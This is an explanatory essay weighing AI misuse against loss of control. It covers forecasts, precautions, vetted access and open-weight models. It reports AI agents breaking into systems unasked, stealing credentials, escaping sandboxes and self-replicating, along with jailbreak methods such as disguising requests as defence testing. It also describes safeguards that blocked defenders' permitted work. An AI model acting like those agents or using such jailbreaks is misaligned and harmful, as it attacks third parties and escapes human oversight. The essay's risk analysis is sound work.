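Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people pay too much attention to whether a superintelligent AI would escape human control. For Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, the more basic danger is the power such an AI would confer, partly by making dangerous technologies easier to create. He developed the argument in *Which Future?* (2026). It goes roughly like this:

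1. A deep understanding of nature can serve good and bad ends. Scientists who learn how a gene therapy can evade the immune system also learn something about how a dangerous virus could.
2. Superintelligent AI would speed up such discoveries, while defences that depend on whole societies would take longer.
3. Alignment makes AI more useful to customers, which speeds up its development.
4. Safeguards can keep dangerous knowledge from users for a while, but people can remove them.

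Nielsen's example of a weak safeguard comes from Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of living things. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, so the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But the model and its training code are public, so Nielsen is nearly certain that people could quickly undo the safeguard with further training. He also cites a 2023 study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model and made it far more helpful for obtaining pandemic viruses.

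On this view, loss of control is a special case of the larger problem of too much concentrated destructive power. Nielsen compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. Societies deal with fire mostly by changing the match's surroundings, through building materials, fire codes and alarms. The United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. Nielsen calls the equivalent measures for AI "external alignment".

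He also describes an American nuclear test in 1954 that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because the designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout killed people, though nobody had intended to harm them and no machine had acted against its instructions. So misuse and loss of control don't cover every way in which powerful knowledge can kill people.

Nielsen seems right that technical alignment can't solve misuse by itself. His claim that safeguards are easy to remove is strongest for open-weight models. In the bird flu case Anthropic reported, its safeguards limited the researcher to weaker models, and the researcher couldn't retrain Claude to get around them. But Nielsen also expects armies and companies to build models with fewer safeguards for their own use, and restrictions on Claude wouldn't stop them.

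The comparison with matches works less well for AI agents, because agents can search for gaps in the systems meant to contain them, as OpenAI's did. An AI that escaped control also might not need a cheap new weapon. If people had put it in charge of power grids and factories, it could do enormous harm with ordinary equipment, and better defences against viruses would be little help. Loss of control is therefore more than an example of dangerous knowledge. Nielsen accepts that preventing it is part of the problem, but he gives it a lower priority.

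Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that several influential alignment methods probably make catastrophic misuse easier. But they see a tradeoff that varies with the method and who can use it, and they think some research could reduce the risk of an AI takeover without helping wrongdoers. One possibility is to give AI limited goals, so that it has less reason to seek power. They describe their conclusion as speculative. It rests on reasoning about the methods, so it can't show how large the tradeoff is.

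### When misuse turns into loss of control

Bengio's 2023 essay describes how misuse could lead to loss of control. He thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one deliberately and give it the explicit goal of destroying humanity or part of it. If the method became public and the hardware cheap enough, one person could do this.

Giving an agent the goal of causing as much damage as possible differs from ordinary misuse partly because the goal has no natural end. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed ones, such as having fun tonight. An agent meant to encrypt one company's files is done once it has encrypted them, but an agent meant to cause as much damage as possible is never done, and the person who launched it might be unable to stop it.

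Bengio wrote in 2023 that AI wasn't yet powerful enough for his scenario. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes part of that scenario more concrete. It considers both people who deliberately release self-copying agents and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Once the copies had spread to other computers, there would be "no single off switch".

The paper also suggests that current systems may lack a lasting motivation to copy themselves. That is somewhat reassuring about AI acting alone, but not about Bengio's scenario, because a person could instruct the AI to copy itself.

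No known case has gone this far. The person would need a very capable model without safeguards, and each copy would need a computer powerful enough to run it. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of self-replication to assess, and their findings conflicted. Both studies are older than the 2026 paper, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In Bengio's scenario, the same disaster involves both dangers, but they remain distinct. It begins as misuse, when a developer might still refuse to supply the model or notice what the person is planning. It becomes loss of control when even that person can no longer control the agent, and catching them would no longer stop the harm.

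### Why keep the distinction?

*The Shadow Self* (2026) defines the terms differently, treating misuse as a subcategory of loss of control. It defines loss of control as any action by an AI agent outside the set of ethical actions, so an agent that helps a burglar is out of control even if it does exactly what the burglar wants. This definition works well enough for studying whether an AI behaves ethically, but it makes it harder to see who is responsible when the AI doesn't.

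If a person intended the harm, the police can look for that person, but if nobody did, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever ran the agent without adequate supervision. Schneier dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it deflects responsibility from the people who gave the agent its task, often employees of the AI companies. Albanese said there would be legal consequences for the Australian incident, even though no human had planned a break-in.

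Responsibility for misuse can extend beyond the criminal. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that model providers can do far more to prevent misuse than businesses that deploy agents built on their models, because providers decide when to release new abilities and who can use them. A provider that ignores obvious warning signs might deserve some of the blame for a customer's crime. But failing to stop a criminal is a different fault from running an agent that attacks strangers when nobody asked it to.

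The distinction also helps people choose remedies. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that misuse and misalignment can interact without sharing causes or needing the same safeguards. Even within alignment research, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds tension between guarding against highly competent but misdirected AI and guarding against incompetent AI. Training an agent to understand people better might stop it from cancelling strangers' gym bookings, but could also make it better at deceiving people.

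Customer identity checks illustrate the difference between the two accounts. They might keep some spies and extortionists away from a powerful model, but they would not have stopped the agents looking for Australian health statistics, because OpenAI seems to have been running those agents itself.

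## Which risk is larger, and can the question be answered?

People who disagree about whether misuse or loss of control is the larger risk are often answering different questions. At least four get mixed together:

1. Which does more harm now?
2. Which is more likely to cause a catastrophe?
3. Which could do more damage at its worst?
4. Which deserves the next dollar, or the next hour of a researcher's time?

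Someone can think, without contradiction, that fraudsters do more harm today, that a runaway AI could do far more damage, and that the next dollar should still go to hospital computer security.

### Harm so far

Misuse now does more harm than loss of control, probably by a wide margin. The FBI recorded $893 million of losses in AI-related complaints for 2025. Even if AI contributed to only a fraction of those losses, that fraction would probably outweigh the harm from agents that stole credentials, copied code and gave a false murder tip without being asked. Misuse may also have contributed to deaths in Boko Haram's attacks, while there are no known deaths from the agents' break-ins in 2026.

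Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and fears that AI will kill everyone, rates the risk from present models as low. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think such fears are mostly misplaced, also say that "rogue" agents are still far from causing serious harm.

Past losses are a reasonable guide to next year's fraud, because fraud is frequent, but a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened.

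### Why some people put misuse first

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) gave an early version of this view in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They were answering a public statement, signed by AI researchers and industry leaders, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and to do it much earlier. Their reasoning is presumably that an AI can be useful to a criminal before it is able to act alone.

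The prediction that misuse would come before loss of control was right for hacking. The GTG-1002 spying campaign was under way by September 2025, and the earliest known break-in that no person had ordered came four months later.

The argument is weaker for harms that almost nobody wants. Many people want to steal money, but very few want to kill everyone, including themselves. Developers also run models that criminals can't get. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, and a model like that can easily cause an accident before criminals are able to use it.

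Lazar and colleagues also argued that harms already happening should come first. If the signatories thought that existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. They weren't, so they presumably thought the danger was some way off. This was a fair challenge in 2023. It is weaker against people who now expect the danger within ten years, although one can still ask why their employers keep building the systems.

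Narayanan and Kapoor developed a fuller version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for enormous effects. They expect those effects to take decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly, and they expect people to stay in control. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They worry more about people using AI for their own ends, which includes terrorism and cyberwarfare but also ordinary business practices that widen inequality. Much of that is legal, so their position is broader than "misuse first".

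The essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome. They deliberately gave no probabilities, so the essay is of limited help in comparing catastrophic risks. A reader could agree that AI will most likely turn out like electricity and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse. A hospital may need years to introduce a new system, but an attacker can start using one immediately. They therefore think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. They are fairly hopeful, because programs that find software flaws far faster than any unaided person have been free for years, and defenders ended up relying on them. But they admit that earlier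 changes caused harm, such as a period when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping websites.

### How the events of 2026 changed their view

Some of these opinions have changed since the summer. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They also said they had underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, so the speed of its progress in hacking surprised them.

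These concessions are substantial because the 2025 essay predicted that people and organisations would keep control of AI, and they can't do that if they skip the basics.

Kapoor and Narayanan still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, though, and want to identify particular dangers and deal with each. They think the urgent one is hacking, because agents can do it without human help. Whether misuse or loss of control is the larger risk therefore matters less to them than to most people in the debate, since a hospital's defences have to withstand an attack whether a person or an agent started it.

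They also think the incidents support their expectation that AI's dangers will grow gradually. The agents' behaviour became notorious while they were still doing little damage and were bad at hiding what they did.

That is a fair description of the Hugging Face case, but the agents people catch are the ones that hide badly. One of Claude's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Claude wasn't trying to hide, as far as anyone has reported.

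The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the original essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. The disagreement about control seems to matter most. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and are cautiously optimistic that if companies invest in better methods, those methods can keep up with better models. The breach doesn't show whether this optimism is justified, because OpenAI hadn't used the methods that already existed.

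### Why others put loss of control first

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade", and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

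Hubinger's low rating of current models doesn't contradict this estimate, which is about systems that don't exist yet. The fear is that AI will start improving AI and produce a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. The modest damage of 2026 is therefore little evidence against the estimate, and that year's break-ins are only indirect evidence for it.

Other well-known people have given similar numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because going really badly may not mean extinction, and Axios gives a time limit only for Hubinger's figure. Axios also points out that "doom" covers wrongdoers with biological weapons as well as machines that escape control, so a high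 number doesn't necessarily favour either account.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die. Someone who doubts that people will build it that way can accept this forecast without being very worried.

Hubinger's figure is better evidence that an informed person takes extinction seriously than that the chance is 10% rather than 1%. Hubinger knows these models far better than most people and had an obvious reason not to embarrass an employer that was preparing to go public. But nobody has a record of forecasting events like this, and people often choose to work on alignment because they were already worried. Axios adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

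Bengio now also emphasises loss of control. His 2023 essay discussed at length people who might build a dangerous AI on purpose. In September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he described autonomous agents as the central threat and wanted guardrails like those for nuclear arms. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called the recent incidents a preview of what losing control looks like. Two weeks later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solution.

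Kapoor and Narayanan see the break-ins mainly as a security failure. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, treats the same break-ins as misalignment and says that managing the risk takes more than cybersecurity. Both explanations are true of the Hugging Face case, because better isolation would have contained the agents, and better-aligned agents wouldn't have attacked. But they lead to different forecasts, because companies can fix careless security with methods they already have, while misalignment could get worse as agents become more capable.

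### Doubts about both

In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport doubts that AI companies can build superintelligence. One reader replied that this is no reason for complacency, because existing agents can exploit small security flaws faster than people can fix them. The reply seems right, but it is a reason to worry about hacking rather than extinction.

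*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a more detailed case. They accept that misuse could kill huge numbers of people and that a rogue AI could cause human extinction, but they consider extinction very unlikely. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran automatically. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could intervene at each step.

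The point that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips is a good one, and many accounts of AI takeover give it too little attention. But it assumes that the AI would look after its own interests. An AI that doesn't much care whether it survives wouldn't be deterred by needing people, and the agents at OpenAI often sacrificed their own chances to help a shared project. An AI could also cause a catastrophe short of extinction without replacing the whole economy.

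Claims about misuse, like those about loss of control, have been criticized as speculative. Subrahmanian notes that claims about AI and terrorism often come from imagined worst cases rather than demonstrated use.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim is about both what will happen and how soon, and a sceptic may doubt only the timing. Someone who expects the same changes to take 50 years should give a much lower figure than Hubinger's for the next decade, but perhaps not for the century.

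### What forecasters have estimated

Researchers have quantified the risk of biological misuse more carefully than anything else in this debate. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

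OpenAI's best model of early 2025 scored higher than teams of experts on a test of that kind, so AI may already have this ability. But the experts' 1.5% estimate also depended on AI having other abilities, so it is not an estimate for current AI. "Human-caused" could also cover laboratory accidents, which are not misuse.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates deaths in a scenario where AI lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, with great uncertainty.

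| Forecast | Who made it | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median of 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gains several abilities |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | One author, with 11 reviewers | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15%, or 1.0% if AI helps as described |
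| Hubinger | One person | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

Part of the biological forecasting has since been tested. Before the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. Most respondents then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028.

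A small revision seems about right, given the trial's limits. The trial does give some reason to suspect that experts overestimate how much AI helps beginners. Nobody has been able to run a similar check on forecasts of extinction.

None of these forecasts compares the same people's estimates of misuse and loss of control. The closest is a tournament the institute held from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. But the tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and its biological questions weren't about attacks that use AI.

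### Multiplying small chances by huge losses

One way to compare a likely disaster with an unlikely but much larger one is to multiply each one's probability by the number of people it would kill. Here is an invented example. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses AI to kill a million people. That gives

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year.

Now suppose that losing control of AI would kill all eight billion people. The yearly chance at which this equals the misuse risk is

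10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125,

or 0.000125%, which is one in 800,000. If the real chance is one in 80,000, loss of control is ten times the larger risk. If it is one in eight million, misuse is. No record of past events could tell these probabilities apart, so the ranking depends on a number that nobody can measure.

The misuse half of the example is close to the bioterrorism estimate of 12,000 deaths. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over the decade, is about 1% a year, or 80 million expected deaths a year, which is over 6,000 times as many. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, loss of control would still be the larger risk by this measure.

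Readers can reasonably be suspicious of a method that gives this result so easily. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so the argument would hold however weak the evidence. They note that people don't set priorities this way. Societies spend relatively little on stopping asteroids, even though one could wipe us out.

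The objection works well against the one-in-800,000 figure, because almost any imagined disaster has a probability slightly above zero. It doesn't work against Hubinger, who thinks the chance is over 10%. Axios points out that nobody would board a plane with those odds. A critic of Hubinger has to argue that the estimate is much too high, as Richards and colleagues try to do with their argument about chips and power stations.

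The example also understates the risk from misuse, because it compares a medium-sized attack with the worst possible loss of control. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes much worse kinds of misuse. AI could help one regime conquer the world or keep power through surveillance and persuasion, and it could make a great-power war more likely and more deadly, up to human extinction. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a war that kills everyone would add 8,000 expected deaths to the original 10,000. A permanent dictatorship might kill relatively few people and still be one of the worst outcomes, so counting deaths would miss most of what is bad about it.

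One route to such a dictatorship starts with precautions against misuse. A government might need more surveillance to catch people building weapons with AI, and then gradually use that surveillance for other purposes.

### Where should the next dollar go?

Even an agreed ranking by size wouldn't be enough to decide where to spend money. In the earlier invented example, the two risks are equal at 10,000 expected deaths a year. If a million dollars spent against misuse cut that risk by a tenth, it would save 1,000 expected lives a year. If the same money cut loss-of-control risk by a hundredth, it would save 100. The figures could just as easily be the other way round, and they would change as the cheapest improvements ran out.

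Kapoor and Narayanan apply this reasoning to loss of control. They think extra money is more likely to do good if spent on methods for containing and monitoring agents than on alignment, because companies have neglected the methods that already exist. That could be true even if alignment is the harder and more important problem in the long run.

The answer also depends on who is allocating the money or time. A virologist can probably do more about biological weapons than about agents that cheat on tests, regardless of which risk is larger overall. A government with a large budget faces a different choice from a researcher with 40 hours a week.

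### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Richards and colleagues argue that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority would take attention from surveillance, cybersecurity and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. They reason that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing. Lazar and colleagues worried that rules designed to stop a future rogue AI would strengthen the companies whose leaders were asking for them.

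In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion in September 2026, and that something similar has happened at least once a year since 2023.

Attention certainly surged, and Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. But that isn't evidence that other subjects got less attention, and none of these writers measures whether officials did less about fraud or hacking as a result. People who already worry about AI might worry about more of its risks. To find out, researchers could compare what legislators and newspapers did about misuse before and after each surge.

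The limited evidence seems mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want governments to do much more about misuse, mostly blame the neglect on the US government being bad at ordinary policymaking, because too many people can block a decision and too many procedures slow it down. That would be a problem even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. They do think it makes dramatic restrictions on AI companies more tempting than the slow work of improving defences, which gives the distraction claim some support. But they also credit the AI safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies, and they share several of its policy proposals.

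The public also hears about misuse and loss of control together. The Axios article that explained extinction forecasts to worried readers put biological weapons and cyberattacks first in its list of researchers' fears. Anthropic published its report on spies, scammers and weapons designers in the same month that Hubinger's estimate made the news.

The argument from limited attention would apply equally in the other direction. If talk of extinction takes time from work on misuse, then work on scams and deepfakes takes time from work on loss of control. The argument is most convincing for a single legislator or research group, who can't work on everything, and least convincing where the same work reduces both risks. Securing a hospital's network, for example, helps protect it against both criminals and AI agents acting outside human control.

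## Which precautions work against which risk?

Most precautions help more with one risk than with the other. For example, training a model to refuse hacking requests hinders a thief, but it may do little to stop an agent that starts hacking without being asked. The table compares the precautions, but its entries are rough judgments because nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Precaution | Against misuse | Against loss of control | Main weakness |
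|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Good against casual users, weaker against persistent ones | Slight | They also block defenders |
| Monitoring and account bans | Moderate, but often late | Useful if developers watch their own agents | Costs privacy |
| Vetted access | Good until a similar model is free to download | Slight | Shuts out some defenders |
| Protecting model files | Good, because it keeps the other safeguards in place | Moderate | Does nothing about models already public |
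| Training better values | Moderate | Potentially large | Hard to verify |
| Defences at the target | Good for hacking, weaker for biology | Good against agents that hack | Slow and uneven |
| Slowing or pausing development | Delays new abilities but leaves existing ones | Potentially large | Needs nearly every leading developer |

### Refusals, filters and bans

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public versions of Claude block most cybersecurity work. The safety nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish testing Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking tasks because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

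This is good evidence that the model resists people who ask openly, but wrongdoers often disguise their requests. The GTG-1002 hackers got Claude's help by pretending to test defences. Some use universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds that worked on Grok 4.5, made by xAI, or on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that learns of a jailbreak can fix it in the models it hosts, so a failure needn't be permanent.

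Monitoring can catch people whose individual requests look innocent, but a ban may come too late. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance system, but the system kept running without Claude. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier considers a stronger form of monitoring, in which models report malicious requests to the authorities. He writes that this "could buy us a few months at best", because models that people run on their own computers won't report anyone. He expects refusals to fail in the long term for similar reasons.

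These precautions do little about loss of control unless developers also apply them to their own agents. OpenAI had loosened its protections for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, who wants companies to monitor agents, limit their permissions and look for unusual behaviour. Hartman accepts that this will make agents somewhat less capable and slower. These ordinary security methods would probably have helped OpenAI, but only if its staff had acted on the warnings. They investigated an alert in June and let the test continue.

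### Vetted access

A developer can also limit its strongest model to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for vetted users who do cybersecurity or biomedical research.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

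| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-ins, writing attack code | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

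Applicants have to prove their identity, and at every level Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. The safeguards may still block some permitted work by approved users.

Attackers can get around vetting by stealing an approved user's login. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month with keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Organisations in the programme must therefore replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. This should limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it won't stop a dishonest employee with a valid account.

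The best evidence that vetted access helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an early Mythos model. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the project started with about 50 members in April. Within about three months, Anthropic said partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, but that number doesn't show how many they fixed.

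Vetting customers does much less to reduce the risk of loss of control. An honest customer's agent can still overstep its task, and many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their own models.

### Protecting the model's files

If someone stole a closed model's files, the model would effectively become open-weight, beyond the developer's control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

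Securing the files could also stop a model from copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people couldn't unplug a leading model because it would copy itself to thousands of machines. Johnson contrasts this with the view of Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who sees "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves this way. They need machines that are effectively supercomputers, which are almost all in data centres.

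Tait seems right that such a model couldn't spread through ordinary home computers. The argument is weaker for smaller models, and a government that stole the files might well have a suitable data centre. An agent also doesn't need to escape to do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on computers that OpenAI owned or rented.

### Training better values

Training a model to care about the right things is the most direct answer to misalignment, and there are some signs of progress. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to break out of its sealed test environment. Models often recognise controlled tests like these, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement carries over to real work.

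Better values might also prevent some misuse, because a model that cared about strangers would be less willing to help someone rob them. But anyone with the model's files can train it further, which might remove those values.

Mythos 5.2 also shows why making a model more dependable can help wrongdoers. Kovacs reports that it is better at finding security flaws and less likely to escape. A hospital's security team would want both improvements, but so would a thief who got hold of the model. Training could reduce this conflict by teaching a model to consider the people its work affects as well as its user's wishes. But such a model would sometimes disobey, and people would have to trust its judgment about when to do so.

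### Open-weight models

Misuse is hardest to prevent with open-weight models, because most of these safeguards require the developer to control access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a release can't be undone, and that people can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse requests.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of its hacking or sensitive biology tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. These models can also be cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At list prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

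Schneier writes that smaller open models, especially groups of them working together, are "just as good as the frontier models". Most measurements disagree.

| Who measured it | What they compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |

The Epoch AI figures come from *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The true gap may be larger than the table suggests: *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. However, private tests may exaggerate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose bugs can make them perform worse.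 Schneier could still be right about groups of models, which these comparisons don't seem to cover.

The gap roughly limits how long safeguards on closed models can keep an ability from a determined criminal. Schneier's "few months" therefore looks about right, though he was referring only to reporting users to the authorities. But a few months can be valuable. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare for defenders who have access to the best closed models, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for the same reason. As long as closed models stay ahead, defenders get a few months' head start on each new ability, and flaws they fix in that time usually stay fixed.

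Those months help less in biology than in cybersecurity. A security team can repair a program in a few days, but building a vaccine factory takes longer than a few months.

### Do defenders need open models?

The best argument for open models comes from the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* quotes Hugging Face's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while the safeguards held up the company's own investigation.

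Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" and are the fastest way to give them what attackers already have. He also thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, according to The Next Web, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry should not release dangerous abilities openly.

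The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that defenders need models that will examine malicious code, but weaker evidence that those models have to be open to everyone, because a defender with vetted access could also have used one. However, Hugging Face would have needed approval in advance, since Anthropic aims to approve even the simplest applications in two days and the break-in took about that long. Vetted users also usually have to let Anthropic keep their data, whereas Hugging Face could keep sensitive material on its own machines.

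Both sides have commercial interests. Hugging Face hosts open models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accuses the leading closed companies of wanting the government "to eliminate their open source competition". He may be right about their motives, but that wouldn't show that open models are safe.

### Defences at the target

Schneier would rather use AI to strengthen the systems that attackers target, because he doubts that anyone can build a model that can repair code but can't break into it. He notes that recent advice from the national security agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand repeats what security professionals have recommended for years, and that the agencies call it more urgent but not new.

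Bernardi and colleagues offer a more general framework. They accept that a dangerous ability will spread and consider three ways to reduce the harm: avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. The table applies all three to one of their examples of misuse and one of loss of control.

| Approach | AI-written phishing emails | AI making high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|
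| Avoid: make the harmful use less likely | Make staff contact details harder to find | Limit automation in some jobs until it proves trustworthy |
| Defend: stop the use from causing harm | Warn staff about suspicious emails and restrict access to sensitive files | Require human oversight and audit decisions before acting on them |
| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Plant false documents so that the thief can't trust the real ones | Remove the AI from its role and share reports of what went wrong |

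Defences at the target can help with both risks. The firewall on the Australian health site, for example, blocked OpenAI's agent much as it would have blocked a human intruder. The framework doesn't show which measures work best, and Bernardi and colleagues present their examples as a way to generate ideas. Remedies depend on survivors and working institutions, so they are little help against the worst versions of either risk.

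Using AI to find more software flaws could backfire if the fixes take too long to reach users, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The method worked for six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each time. Many organisations add to the delay by installing updates slowly.

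Improving defences is probably the most useful response to hacking because it still works after a powerful model becomes public. Improving defences in biology is slower and more expensive. Better defences also help less against an AI that people have already put in charge of something important, because that AI doesn't need to break in.

### Slowing or pausing development

Slowing AI development would give defenders and alignment researchers more time. It would work better against loss of control than against misuse, because the AI that Hubinger and others fear most doesn't exist yet, while criminals could keep using the models they already have.

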